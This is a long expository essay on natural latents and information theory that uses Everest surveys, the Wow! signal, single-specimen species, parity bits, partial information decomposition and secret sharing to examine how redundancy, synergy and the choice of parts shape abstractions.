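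If each survey of Mount Everest is a chunk, the mountain's height is the latent. Suppose an observer knows only that Everest is one of the highest mountains in the Himalayas, at about 8,500 metres, give or take 300. If each survey is typically wrong by a metre, two surveys share about 7.7 bits of information about the height.

Agreement between surveys of Everest is good evidence only if they don't share the same errors. Surveyors measure height from sea level, which they have to estimate for a place hundreds of kilometres inland. Two teams that relied on the same faulty estimate would get the same wrong height. The teams must also measure the same thing. A Chinese team reported 8,844.43 metres in 2005, about 4 metres less than the other figures, because it measured the rock beneath the snow.

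The chunks can also be the same system at different times. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, compare the states of one gas at two well-separated times. The wind on Everest's summit on a particular day in 1955 gives practically no information about the wind there on a particular day in 2020, but the mountain's shape hardly changed in between. The mountain moves about 4 centimetres a year, so a perfect map from 1955 would have been off by less than 3 metres in 2020.

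Small patches of the mountain work less well as the parts in this test. The rock at the summit is limestone that formed on a sea floor, so a geologist could learn from almost any piece of it that the top of Everest was once under water, but not from a piece of granite found much lower down. The geologist couldn't work out the mountain's height from either piece. Strong redundancy therefore holds for the height across surveys and for the summit's origin across pieces of the summit, but for neither across all pieces of the mountain.

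The information shared by views of Everest gives a concept of Everest, not of mountains in general. Wentworth and Lorell similarly separate the general properties of dogs from the details of one dog. A hundred photographs of a three-legged dog all show three legs, so having three legs is part of the concept of that dog, but not of the concept of dogs in general. In the same way, a height of 8,848 metres is specific to Everest, while thin, cold air at the top is common to high mountains. Someone who had only seen Everest couldn't tell which of these facts would apply to other mountains.

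### Learning in one encounter, applying in another

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1998 that a child's concepts of Mama, milk and mice have the same basic structure, even though Mama is an individual, milk is a stuff and mice are a kind. She called all three "substances", meaning things a person can learn about in one encounter and use that knowledge in another, because something real connects the encounters and not just luck. Someone who learns on Monday that a friend speaks Greek can rely on it on Friday.

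This is close to Wentworth's idea that a good abstraction can be learned from many places and applied in many places. Millikan's encounters correspond to chunks, and what carries over from one encounter to the next corresponds to the latent. She counts individuals as substances, so her account already covers Everest. Her account requires a real connection between the encounters, whereas the criterion requires only a pattern in the probabilities. Her account also has no equivalent of mediation, so a substance need not explain everything its encounters have in common.

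Millikan stressed that people must be able to recognise a substance when they meet it again. The mathematics of natural latents assumes this recognition has already been done, because it starts from a given list of chunks. Many Europeans mistakenly believed that Everest and Gauri Sankar, a peak nearly 60 kilometres away, were the same mountain, until a British officer, Henry Wood, settled the question in 1903. Redundancy can help to catch such mistakes. Gauri Sankar is about 1,700 metres lower than Everest, so if a list of chunks mixed views of the two peaks, the heights measured from them would differ by far more than surveying errors could explain.

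### What a second instance saves

The difference between a concept of an individual and a concept of a kind can be put in terms of storage. Suppose that m instances share k bits of information and that instance i also has rᵢ bits of its own. Storing every instance separately takes

mk + r₁ + … + rₘ bits

Storing the shared part once takes

k + r₁ + … + rₘ bits

The saving is (m − 1)k bits. When there are two instances, this is k, the mutual information between them.

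The formula applies to views of one object as well as to members of a kind. If a hundred photographs of Everest each contain the same 1,000 bits about its shape, storing those bits once in a concept of Everest saves 99,000 bits. But if an observer knows of no other mountain, m is 1 for the concept "mountain" and the saving is zero, because moving facts from a file on Everest to a file on mountains leaves the total unchanged. The concept "mountain" starts to save storage when the observer learns of a second mountain. K2, at 8,611 metres, also has thin, cold air at the top, so the observer can store that fact once for both.

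The formula leaves out the label that each instance needs to point to the shared information. If a label takes p bits, the saving falls to (m − 1)k − mp, so two instances must share more than 2p bits for there to be any saving. Picking out one of about two million named species takes 21 bits, so two specimens must share more than 42 bits before filing them together saves anything. They usually do, since the stretch of DNA that zoologists commonly use to identify animals is about 650 letters long and can hold up to 1,300 bits.

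A person who creates a kind for a single instance is therefore betting that there will be more. If the probability of finding a second instance is q, the expected saving from that instance is qk, before subtracting the length of the labels. The concept can still be justified when q is low if k is large, meaning that the instances would have a great deal in common.

### A signal in one beam

On 15 August 1977, the Big Ear radio telescope at Ohio State University picked up a strong signal in a narrow band near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen gas in space emits radio waves. The astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" beside it on the printout. Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Arecibo Wow! II* that the telescope had two receiving horns, which viewed the same point in the sky about three minutes apart. The signal appeared in only one horn, and nobody knows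 which one because the equipment combined their outputs.

The Wow! signal lasted for six lines of the printout, each covering about 12 seconds. Its strength, in units of the background noise, was 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5. A fixed point in the sky would produce a rise and fall like this as the Earth's rotation carried the telescope's beam across it. A bell curve fitted to the middle four readings predicts about 4 for the first and 7 for the last. Each prediction is off by about 2, which is reasonable given noise of about 1 in every reading and the uncertainty of extending the curve. The six readings are therefore parts of one event, and they share information about how strong the signal was and when the beam crossed it.

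There is no comparable redundancy between one pass of the telescope and another. The other horn did not detect the signal. According to Méndez and colleagues, only one other scan that month covered the same point in the sky, 48 hours later, and the signal has not reappeared in extensive later searches. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory's *Arecibo Wow!* page lists ten telescopes that have looked for it, including Big Ear. An observer with the data from all these other passes could not tell that the signal had ever existed.

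The signal itself was once highly redundant. Méndez and colleagues put its peak brightness at more than 250 janskys in a channel 10 kilohertz wide, which means that more than 26,000 photons per second reached every square metre of the side of the Earth facing the source. Any large enough telescope tuned to the right frequency and pointed at the right place could have recorded it, but no other record is known. The waves that missed the Earth are now 49 light years away.

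Books, articles and films reproduce the printout many times, but every copy comes from one sheet of paper. As with the clerks' ledger, the natural latent over the copies is the printed record rather than the signal itself.

The rest of the archive is more useful than further copies of that page. Marc Abel, a former volunteer at the telescope, photographed more than 75,000 pages of printouts between 2006 and 2017. Méndez and colleagues transcribed the pages from 13 to 17 August 1977 and used data from other periods to check their methods. They found that the telescope's clock had been wrong by some seconds, which affects the position they calculate for the source. The other pages contain no trace of the signal, but they share information about the telescope with the page that does, and knowing the telescope better makes that single record more informative. Méndez and colleagues revised the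 signal's brightness and frequency and narrowed its position to two small fields, one for each horn.

They also consider a natural origin more likely than radio interference. *Arecibo Wow! I* (2024) had proposed a natural mechanism, which the Planetary Habitability Laboratory describes as a cloud of hydrogen that brightened suddenly when a burst of radiation from another object hit it. According to Scientific American's *The Wow! Signal Might Not Have Been Aliens*, the team found eight similar signals in about an hour of 2020 observations by the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. They were 50 to 100 times weaker than the Wow! signal.

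If all nine signals came from hydrogen clouds, the Wow! signal belongs to a kind with at least nine members, which share a narrow band near the same frequency. But its sudden brightening would be what made it remarkable, and the laboratory suggests that this may be the first such flare on record. If so, m is still 1 for flares of this sort. More could turn up, since *The Ohio SETI Program* (2026) reports that most of Big Ear's observations remain unexplored.

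### Naming a species from one specimen

Biologists often name species from a single specimen. *The Prevalence of Single-Specimen/Locality Species in Insect Taxonomy* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,811 new insect species described in one journal between 2009 and 2017. Of these, 1,036 (21.5%) had a single specimen, and about half had fewer than five. The paper also cites a survey by Lim, Balke and Meier (2012), which found that 123 of 695 species (17.7%) were known from one specimen.

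With one specimen there are no other members of the species to compare, so the chunks have to be the specimen's separate features. Each feature can provide evidence that the specimen belongs to an unknown species, but only to someone who knows how much such features vary within and between related species. *How to describe a cryptic species?*, which names five sea slug species from the DNA of one individual each, gives the usual justification for naming a species from one specimen, which is that the specimen's combination of features is very unlikely to fall within the variation of any other species.

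Suppose a biologist compares ten features of a new specimen with those of the most similar known species. Each feature has a 1% chance of differing if the specimen belongs to that species and a 50% chance if it belongs to a new one. Before the comparison, the biologist thinks there is a 1% chance that the species is new. The table shows how that probability changes with the number of features that differ.

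| Features that differ, out of ten | Probability of a new species |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

If many features differ, the biologist can ignore several of them and reach the same conclusion, so the information is redundant across the features. The 1% and 50% figures come from other species, so one beetle specimen can be more informative than one radio signal. Entomologists have described about 850,000 insect species to compare the beetle with, but nobody had a comparable catalogue of brief radio signals in 1977.

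The calculation assumes that the features vary independently within a species, but one cause can change many of them together. A larva differs from an adult of the same species in almost every visible feature, and an injury or a developmental defect can alter several. The specimen's cells help here because nearly all of them contain the same DNA, which does not change when a larva becomes an adult. But because the cells all come from one animal, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than a few about how much the species varies.

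Biologists again have to rely on related species for that. Suppose the typical number of bristles varies five times as much between species as individual counts do within one species. The count on a single specimen then provides about 1.9 bits of information about the count on any other member of its species, including members nobody has caught yet. It would provide none if the number of bristles varied as widely within a species as across all species together.

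A single specimen can lack some of its species' properties. Cazabonne, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Singleton-based species names and fungal rarity* that a lone fungus may lack the sexual structures that distinguish it from its relatives, or may be too immature to show them. They still encourage biologists to name a new species, however few specimens there are, if several independent sources of data support it. This fits the criterion well, since a biologist would learn less from ten measurements of one feature than from one measurement of each of ten unrelated features.

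Naming a species is useful only if other people can recognise it. Thessen, Patterson and Murray (2012), in *The Taxonomic Significance of Species That Have Only Been Observed Once*, tested this on *Gymnodinium*, a genus of single-celled plankton. Of its 268 living species, 103 had been seen only in the sample used to first describe them. They judged most of these descriptions too poor to identify a species and concluded that the genus contains only 234 identifiable species.

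However, a single cell was sometimes enough. The biologists Kofoid and Swezy described *Gymnodinium amphora* in 1921 from one cell found off California, in 544 words with two drawings. Other observers have since reported it from the Mediterranean and the Gulf of Mexico. They may not all have seen the same species, because a vague description could fit several, but the description at least gave them something to compare their cells with.

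### Properties that occur together

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, developed from the 1980s onwards, fits the specimens better than Millikan's. He described a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. For species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and the way bodies develop.

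Boyd's properties are chunks, as height and colour are in the field of tulips and sunflowers, and the kind is the latent that they share. His account also explains why a biologist can trust a cluster after seeing it once. The mechanisms that hold together the properties of related species probably do the same for the new one. Astronomers had no established mechanism for the Wow! signal, so they couldn't tell which of its properties belonged together. The position of its source and its frequency might each have been important or accidental. If the hydrogen-cloud explanation is right, the frequency was essential and the exact position was not.

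The criterion is less demanding than Boyd's account because it does not require a mechanism. In a small sample, properties can occur together by accident, and only a mechanism or more data can rule this out. With a single instance, there are no more data of the same kind, so ruling out accident depends mostly on knowledge of mechanisms.

### Unique things without a natural concept

A unique thing can have a natural latent. There is only one universe, for example, and its background radiation has nearly the same temperature in any patch of the sky, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The criterion covers individuals that last long enough for people to examine them repeatedly, such as Everest, and events that leave many separate traces, such as the asteroid impact. It also covers a species with one specimen if the specimen has enough independent features and known relatives.

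The redundancy test doesn't cover facts that only one part of a system contains, such as how the snow grains on Everest's summit were arranged one afternoon. It also doesn't cover the source of the Wow! signal, because the signal's six readings don't determine what the source was. Some unique things have a natural concept for only one person. If someone overhears a remark that nobody else hears or writes down, they can recall it on many later days, so information about it is redundant across those days. But everyone else depends on that person's memory, as everyone who studies the Wow! signal depends on one printout.

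## Three bits with even parity: information that no single part carries

The redundancy test also has trouble with facts that several parts reveal together but none reveals alone, which information theorists call synergistic information.

Suppose three bits, A, B and C, always have an even sum, and the four possible states, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely. If you learn that A is 0, B is still as likely to be 0 as 1, and so is C. Any two of the bits are independent, so their mutual information is zero, but together they determine the third. The three bits have 2 bits of entropy, one less than three independent fair bits would have, and no pair accounts for the difference.

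Storage engineers use this arrangement to protect data against disk failure. One disk holds the exclusive-or of the data on two others (1 where they differ, 0 where they agree), so the three disks have even parity at every position. Engineers can rebuild any one failed disk from the other two, but they lose some of the data if two fail at once.

### Redrawing one bit, then two

Resampling one bit at a time never changes the state, because the other two bits determine its value, as with the disks. The system conserves all 2 bits of information, although no two of the three parts share any. With a thousand bits and the same rule, it would conserve 999.

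The later definitions give different results for the three bits. In the weak sense, the whole state is an exact natural latent. Any two bits determine it, so weak redundancy holds exactly, and it mediates because no uncertainty remains once it is known. In the strong sense, no exact natural latent exists, because only a constant can be recovered from every single bit, and a constant leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained.

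The weak natural latent isn't much of an abstraction, because it is a complete copy of the system. No smaller mediator exists. If a latent left two states possible, say 000 and 011, B and C would both be uncertain but always equal, so they wouldn't be independent. Any other two states would also leave two of the bits dependent.

We can also keep one bit, chosen at random, and redraw the other two together. For example, if the kept bit is A = 0, B and C become 00 or 11 with equal probability. The state stays the same half the time and moves to each of the other three states one time in six. The state carries 0.21 bits of information about the original after one redraw, 0.025 after two, and less than a ten-thousandth of a bit after five. Three copies of one coin toss keep their value however many times we repeat this, because the kept copy determines the other two.

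Wentworth, replying to Chan, Lang and Jenner, said that the procedure should redraw small sets of variables together, so that information held by only two variables doesn't count as conserved. The strictness of the criterion then depends on how many chunks are redrawn at once. Information survives the redrawing of any k out of n chunks exactly when every group of n − k chunks determines it. Weak redundancy is the case where k = 1, and strong redundancy is the case where k = n − 1.

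Redrawing two bits at a time erases the information in the parity example, but not in every example like it. The error-correcting Hamming code stores four bits of data in seven bits, and any three of the seven are independent. Any two permitted strings differ in at least three places, so redrawing two bits at a time never changes anything, and all four bits of data survive. Redrawing three at a time eventually erases them, but longer codes can withstand the redrawing of larger sets.

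In Wentworth's infinite systems, a simple remedy is to require that information survive redrawing any finite number of variables. The critics also wanted a theory for finite systems, and didn't yet see how to make this remedy work there.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to measure synergy separately from redundancy. Their partial information decomposition takes a target S and two sources, R₁ and R₂, and splits what the sources reveal about the target into four amounts:

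I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundant + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergistic

I(S; R₁) = redundant + unique to R₁

I(S; R₂) = redundant + unique to R₂

Three equations can't fix four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition of one of them. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as

I_min = Σ P(s) · minᵢ I(S = s; Rᵢ)

Here I(S = s; Rᵢ) is the average number of bits by which seeing Rᵢ reduces an observer's surprise at the outcome s. For each outcome, the formula uses the smaller of the two sources' values.

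Suppose R₁ and R₂ are independent fair bits and S is their exclusive-or, so the three bits have even parity. An observer who sees only R₁ still gives each value of S a probability of one half, so R₁ alone provides no information about S. The same is true of R₂. The redundant part and both unique parts are therefore zero. R₁ and R₂ together determine S, so the full 1 bit of information they provide about it is synergistic.

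An older measure, interaction information, gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Suppose both sources also show the same random colour, and the target includes that colour. There is now 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, so the difference is zero, as it would be if the sources carried no information about the target. Williams and Beer attributed the measure's puzzling negative values to this mixing of synergy and redundancy.

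Their own measure, I_min, has a different fault. It compares how much the sources reveal about the target without checking whether they reveal the same thing. Suppose the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is a record of both. Either coin cuts the four possible records to two, which reduces surprise by 1 bit whatever the outcome, so I_min reports 1 bit of redundancy. But each coin reveals a different toss, so the sensible answer is 1 unique bit each and no redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that I_min fails to capture redundancy fully and offered a replacement. Later proposals often require that independent sources share no information about a target that is just a record of both. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give an explicit formula for two sources that meets this requirement and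 the others on their list.

With three sources, the method fails on the even-parity bits. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, explain a known counterexample in which the sources are A, B and C and the target is all three together. An observer can learn A's value from A alone or from B and C jointly, so the method counts this information as one part of 1 bit. It counts another such part for B and another for C. The parts add up to 3 bits, but the system contains only 2, because any two of the values determine the third.

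For this three-variable case, Lyu and colleagues make the sum match the total information by leaving out one of the three equal parts. They also show that no general formula can recover the total from the parts alone, because two larger systems can have identical parts and still differ in total information.

Other reasonable requirements also conflict. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that three of them can't all hold: that no part of the decomposition is negative, that relabelling the target changes nothing, and that shared information about a two-part target adds up step by step. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) finds another conflict for three or more sources. Its counterexample has a target bit T and a coin C, with the larger and the smaller of the two as sources. If C is 0, the smaller is always 0,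 and if C is 1, the larger is always 1. So for an observer who knows C, one of the sources carries no information about T, and the two share none.

If T and C are independent fair coins, an observer who doesn't know C gets 0.311 bits about T from each source alone but only 0.5 bits from both together, so the sources must share at least 0.123 bits about T. Adding C to both sources should not remove that overlap.

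These results make it unwise to rely on any single value for the synergy in a large system. Extreme cases such as the exclusive-or are safer, because every sensible measure for two sources counts the whole bit as synergy.

### Matching keys, secret messages and sameness

Some ordinary concepts are close to this extreme. Suppose you have two door keys, each with ten cuts at one of six depths. Half the time the second key is a copy of the first, and otherwise its cuts are random. You can't learn anything from either key alone about whether the two match, but you can find out by comparing them, apart from a 1 in 60 million chance that random keys agree. "These two keys match" is therefore synergistic with respect to the keys.

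Learning that the keys match creates redundancy, because either key then gives you the full pattern of the other, which is about 26 bits.

The match is also redundant if each chunk is a stretch of both keys instead of a whole key. For example, one chunk can be the first five cuts of both keys, and the other the last five. Keys that don't match agree on all five cuts in a chunk only once in 7,776 cases, so comparing the keys in either chunk leaves about 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the match. The two comparisons are independent once you know whether the keys match, so matching is a very good natural latent over them. Someone who holds both keys can easily form the concept, but two people with one key each can't.

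In encryption, the message bit, the key bit and the transmitted bit can have exactly the even-parity structure. The sender picks a random key bit and transmits the exclusive-or of the message and the key. Someone with only the transmitted bit or only the key learns nothing about the message, but anyone with both can read it.

The transmission and the key can be strongly correlated even though neither alone reveals anything about the message. Suppose the message is "attack" (0) nine times in ten and "retreat" (1) otherwise. The transmitted bit then equals the key bit 90% of the time, so the two share 0.531 bits, like the coin and its faulty record. None of that shared information is about which message was sent. The message has 0.469 bits of entropy, all of it synergistic. People still have a good concept of the message because it is redundant across two other chunks, the sender's memory and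 the receiver's decoded copy.

"Same or different" is harder. For two fair coins it is their exclusive-or, so neither coin alone reveals it. A reader of *Natural Abstractions* raised a similar difficulty about the number three. The floor of the reader's room had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on it, and none of these alone reveals that there are three things. The number is not weakly redundant either, because removing one thing leaves two.

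Several photographs of the floor would all show three things, so the count is redundant across photographs. This redundancy explains how people agree about this floor, but not why they use one concept for three sweaters, three days and three mistakes, which have nothing else in common. Sameness is just as general. The criterion finds information that the parts of a particular system share, while these concepts describe a relation that can hold between parts of any system. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that the theory doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts, and sameness and number seem to be the clearest examples of what it omits.

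### Emergence as synergy

A rival view uses synergy as the mark of a large-scale property. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines a causally emergent feature as one that can be computed from the present state of a system's parts and that predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts by itself. The paper proves that a system has such a feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future.

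Their simplest example is a row of bits that changes at random, except that its parity usually stays the same. Even the whole present state doesn't help predict any single bit at the next step, but the present parity predicts the next parity. They also prove that a feature can't be emergent if a single part determines it. Exact strong redundancy requires every part to determine the latent, so a latent that passes that test can't be emergent over the same parts.

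An example with five lamps shows how the two criteria select different variables. On any day all five lamps have the same colour, red or blue. Each lamp is also on or off at random, and the only pattern from day to day is in whether the number of lit lamps is even or odd. Both the colour and this parity carry over to the next day with a probability of 90%. Rosas and colleagues provide a practical test, which scores a feature V of parts X¹, …, Xⁿ by

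Ψ = I(V today; V tomorrow) − Σⱼ I(Xʲ today; V tomorrow)

A positive score is enough to show that V is emergent. The table gives the results in bits.

| | Colour | Parity of the number of lit lamps |
|---|---|---|
| What one lamp reveals about today's value | 1 | 0 |
| What four lamps reveal about today's value | 1 | 0 |
| What today's value reveals about tomorrow's | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Score Ψ | −2.12 | 0.53 |

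The redundancy test selects the colour, which is an exact natural latent over the lamps. The emergence test selects the parity. Both variables predict themselves equally well, so the tests differ only in where an observer must be able to find the variable. The result also depends on how the system is divided into chunks. If each chunk is the state of all five lamps on one day, the parity is as redundant as the colour, since any one day's state reveals both. If both always carried over from one day to the next, the pair would be an exact natural latent between today and tomorrow.

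The test can also miss a feature that individual parts predict well. Rosas and colleagues simulated ten bird-like agents that fly towards the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions, and tested whether the flock's centre was an emergent feature. With moderate avoidance, the test detected emergence. With very little avoidance, the agents circled a slowly moving centre and the score was negative, because each agent predicted the centre well and the formula subtracts the information they share once for every agent. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a negative score is inconclusive. The redundancy criterion would favour the centre in these tight flocks, because one agent's position is a good guide to it.

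Rosas and colleagues also applied the test to the Game of Life, where Wentworth's attempt to compute abstractions had basically failed. On a grid of 225 cells, they set two of the game's moving patterns on a collision course and used the types of pattern present as the feature. The feature scored 0.58, and knowing the types before the collision gave only about 0.009 bits of information about any single cell afterwards. This is good evidence that the patterns are collective, but the researchers supplied the list of pattern types. Resampling was meant to find such features without anyone specifying them in advance, which is harder.

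### Using both together

Synergy and redundancy can occur in the same system, and which one dominates can depend on what is being predicted. Lyu and colleagues also tested their measures on the Ising model of a magnet. When they predicted local behaviour, redundancy peaked near the critical temperature and synergy was low. When they predicted the order of the whole magnet, synergy became dominant after the transition. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs*, from January 2026, treats components of large language models as the parts and finds mostly synergistic interactions in the middle layers and redundant ones in the early and late layers.

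Thane Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) describes how a system might learn a hierarchy of abstractions by combining synergy with redundancy. For every subset of the variables, the algorithm looks for a synergistic variable, one that reveals as much as possible about the whole subset and nothing about any smaller part of it. It adds these to the original variables, then extracts the information that variables in the enlarged set share.

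He uses this to explain why a dog is recognisable although no single atom reveals that it belongs to a dog. A DNA string, the shape of a skull and the sound of a bark each depend on many parts in combination, and each is enough to identify the animal. Once you know the animal, these features are roughly independent. "Dog" is then a natural latent over synergistic features. This account seems better than one based on synergy or redundancy alone, because it uses synergy to build the features and redundancy to compare them.

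His definition of synergy is too strict for real features, though. In one of his examples, eight adjacent cells are switched on in a grid of 100 by 100, and the synergistic variable is the shape they make. A single cell reveals almost nothing about the shape, but the other 9,999 cells show it completely unless the missing cell is one of the eight, which happens 0.08% of the time. The shape is therefore almost perfectly weakly redundant, and doesn't satisfy his requirement that every smaller part reveal nothing. Rosas and colleagues' version, which counts information that no group of k or fewer parts provides, fits this case better.

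Ruthenis also acknowledges that his scheme counts some information twice. Two independent bits have 2 bits of entropy, but his list describes them with 3 because it includes their exclusive-or. Lyu and colleagues found the same surplus in the even-parity bits. Ruthenis tentatively suggests that synergistic information describes what kind of system the observer is looking at. For example, three independent fair coins become dependent once someone learns that their sum is even. He warns that this idea is new and may be flawed.

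A commenter asked Ruthenis why he didn't use redundancy for the whole hierarchy and accept that it would be only approximate where synergy occurs. Ruthenis doubted that anyone could ignore such a major feature of reality. The commenter also suggested treating the exclusive-or as an effect of the two bits, so that the model stores the rule instead of a third bit. That would remove the double counting when the direction of causation is clear, as it is for an encrypted transmission. The even-parity bits are symmetrical, so someone would have to choose a direction arbitrarily. Either way, searching through subsets of variables is a serious practical obstacle, because 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets.

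Another suggestion, from a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work, is to replace the choice between weak and strong redundancy with Williams and Beer's redundancy lattice. Each point of the lattice is a list of groups of chunks in which no group contains another. A latent is redundant at that point if every group on the list at least approximately determines it. Strong redundancy uses the list of single chunks, and weak redundancy uses the list of all groups that leave out one chunk. In the even-parity system, the value of A is redundant at the point that lists A alone and the pair B and C.

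The groups can differ in size, whereas redrawing k chunks at a time fixes their size. The list for a dog could include the atoms of one DNA string and the much larger group of atoms in its skull. The reader suggested preferring latents with long lists of small groups and combining this with mediation. Natural latents could then join the pool of chunks, so later latents could build on them.

This approach avoids the dispute over partial information decomposition because it tests one latent at a time, measuring how much uncertainty about it each group leaves, and doesn't need any amounts to add up. It gives no way to weigh a long list of large groups against a short list of small ones. It also makes the search larger, since three chunks have 18 possible lists and six have more than 7.8 million.

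## One picture cut up in different ways: how the choice of parts matters

Whether information is redundant depends on the choice of chunks, which someone has to make before applying the test. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. But under some other ways of dividing the same picture, the chunks share no information about the colour.

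### Four ways to divide a bicycle frame

Suppose a close-up photograph of 1,600 pixels shows only paint of a single colour. The camera records three numbers for each pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue. The paint's true value for each is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below medium grey, independently of the other two. The paint therefore has eight equally likely colours, and identifying its colour takes 3 bits. Each recorded number also includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one unit.

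Judging from one pixel whether the paint has more or less red than grey gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, and one pixel leaves about 1.5 of the colour's 3 bits uncertain. Averaging a patch of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter of a unit and leaves less than a thousandth of a bit uncertain. The patches are independent once the colour is known, so the colour is a very good natural latent over 100 such patches.

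The chunks could instead be the three colour channels, meaning all the red numbers, all the green ones and all the blue ones. The red channel shows whether the paint has a lot of red but gives no information about green or blue, so the channels share nothing. This depends on the range of paints, because if a factory made only black and white bicycles, every channel would provide the same single bit. It also depends on the picture. In a photograph of a whole bicycle against a grey wall, the outline appears in all three channels, because the frame is lighter or darker than the wall in each.

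A picture is also the sum of an overall average and many wave patterns, from broad ripples to fine stripes. If one chunk is the average and each of the others is the strength of one pattern, then in the close-up only the average contains information about the paint. The other 1,599 chunks are pure noise, and all of the chunks are independent of each other. In the photograph of the whole bicycle, the edges of the frame contribute to many patterns, so someone who knew the outline could work out the paint from any of the stronger ones.

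| Division of the close-up | What one chunk reveals about the paint, in bits | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 pixels | 1.5 | None that a single pixel determines |
| 100 patches of 16 pixels | 3 | The colour |
| 3 colour channels | 1 | A constant |
| 1,600 wave patterns | 3 for the average, 0 for the rest | A constant |

### Two bits, each stored twice

A smaller example shows the same effect without noise. A computer has four memory cells. Cells 1 and 2 both hold a random bit A, and cells 3 and 4 both hold an independent random bit B.

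If one chunk is cells 1 and 3 and the other is cells 2 and 4, each chunk has a copy of both bits, so the chunks share 2 bits and the natural latent is the pair (A, B). If one chunk is cells 1 and 2 and the other is cells 3 and 4, the first has only A and the second only B, so the chunks share nothing, although the contents of the memory haven't changed.

If each cell is a separate chunk, no strong natural latent exists. Only a constant can be read from each cell alone, and a constant leaves 2 bits of dependence between the cells unexplained. The pair (A, B) is still a natural latent in the weak sense, because any three cells reveal both bits.

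### What happens when chunks merge

Suppose Λ is a natural latent over the chunks X₁, …, Xₙ, in the strong sense, and somebody merges them into a smaller number of chunks Y₁, …, Yₘ. Each merged chunk contains at least one of the original chunks, and extra evidence never raises conditional entropy, so

H(Λ | Yⱼ) ≤ H(Λ | Xᵢ) for every Xᵢ inside Yⱼ

Merging therefore can't increase the redundancy error. Let D be the dependence that remains between chunks once Λ is known, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for mediation. It splits into two parts:

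D(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = D(Y₁, …, Yₘ | Λ) + Σⱼ D(the original chunks inside Yⱼ | Λ)

None of these terms can be negative, so merging can't increase the mediation error either. Λ is therefore a natural latent over the merged chunks, with errors no larger than before.

The merged chunks also share no new information, because Λ mediates between them and so determines any other latent that is redundant over them. If two large patches of the frame share something besides the colour, such as a pattern of scratches, the smaller patches inside them can't have been independent given the colour.

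There must be at least two merged chunks. If everything went into one chunk, any function of it would pass both tests, and the latent would no longer be unique. The argument also requires strong redundancy, because merging parts can destroy a weak natural latent. The pair (A, B) is a weak natural latent over the four memory cells, but merging cells 1 and 2 into one chunk and cells 3 and 4 into another puts both copies of A in the same chunk, and (A, B) is no longer a natural latent.

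This result relaxes an assumption of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating between observers, that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same chunks. Suppose Alice compares the left and right halves of the frame while Bob compares the top and bottom halves. Both can build their halves by merging the same small patches. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions about those patches, and the patches have a natural latent, both will find it.

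### Merging that creates a natural latent

Merging fine chunks can create a natural latent when the separate chunks have none. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people so that only a large enough group can recover it.

Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts. The person who has the secret picks a random slope, also from 0 to 4, and gives person x the share

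share = secret + slope × x (modulo 5)

If the secret is 3 and the slope is 2, persons 1 to 4 receive 0, 2, 4 and 1. Person 1, who holds 0, learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the five possible secrets exactly one slope would have produced that share. Persons 2 and 3 together can subtract their shares to get the slope, 4 − 2 = 2, and then the secret, 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5. Any other two people can also recover the secret.

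The secret and the slope together have 4.64 bits of entropy, and each share has 2.32. Any two shares are independent, so the largest latent that every share determines on its own is a constant. Only a latent that determines both the secret and the slope can make all four shares conditionally independent.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, an essay on the same framework, explains that a natural latent exists when the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator coincide. Merging parts never breaks redundancy or mediation, so it never shrinks the largest redundant latent or enlarges the smallest mediator. The table gives their sizes in bits.

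| Division of the four shares | Largest redundant latent | Smallest mediator | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each share separate | 0 | 4.64 | None |
| Share 1, share 2, shares 3 and 4 together | 0 | 4.64 | None |
| Share 1, the other three together | 2.32 | 2.32 | Share 1 |
| Shares 1 and 2 together, shares 3 and 4 together | 4.64 | 4.64 | The secret and the slope |

Two of the divisions have natural latents, but the latents differ, and share 1 reveals nothing about the secret. The right division here depends on who can talk to whom. If two couples each hold two shares, both couples know the secret, but if four strangers hold one share each, none of them knows it. A stranger with one share still doesn't know it when the other three form a group.

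### Who chose the parts?

Lang and Jenner objected that a person who starts with a list of pencils has already done much of the abstracting. It also isn't clear what the analysis would show if somebody described the same world in other variables.

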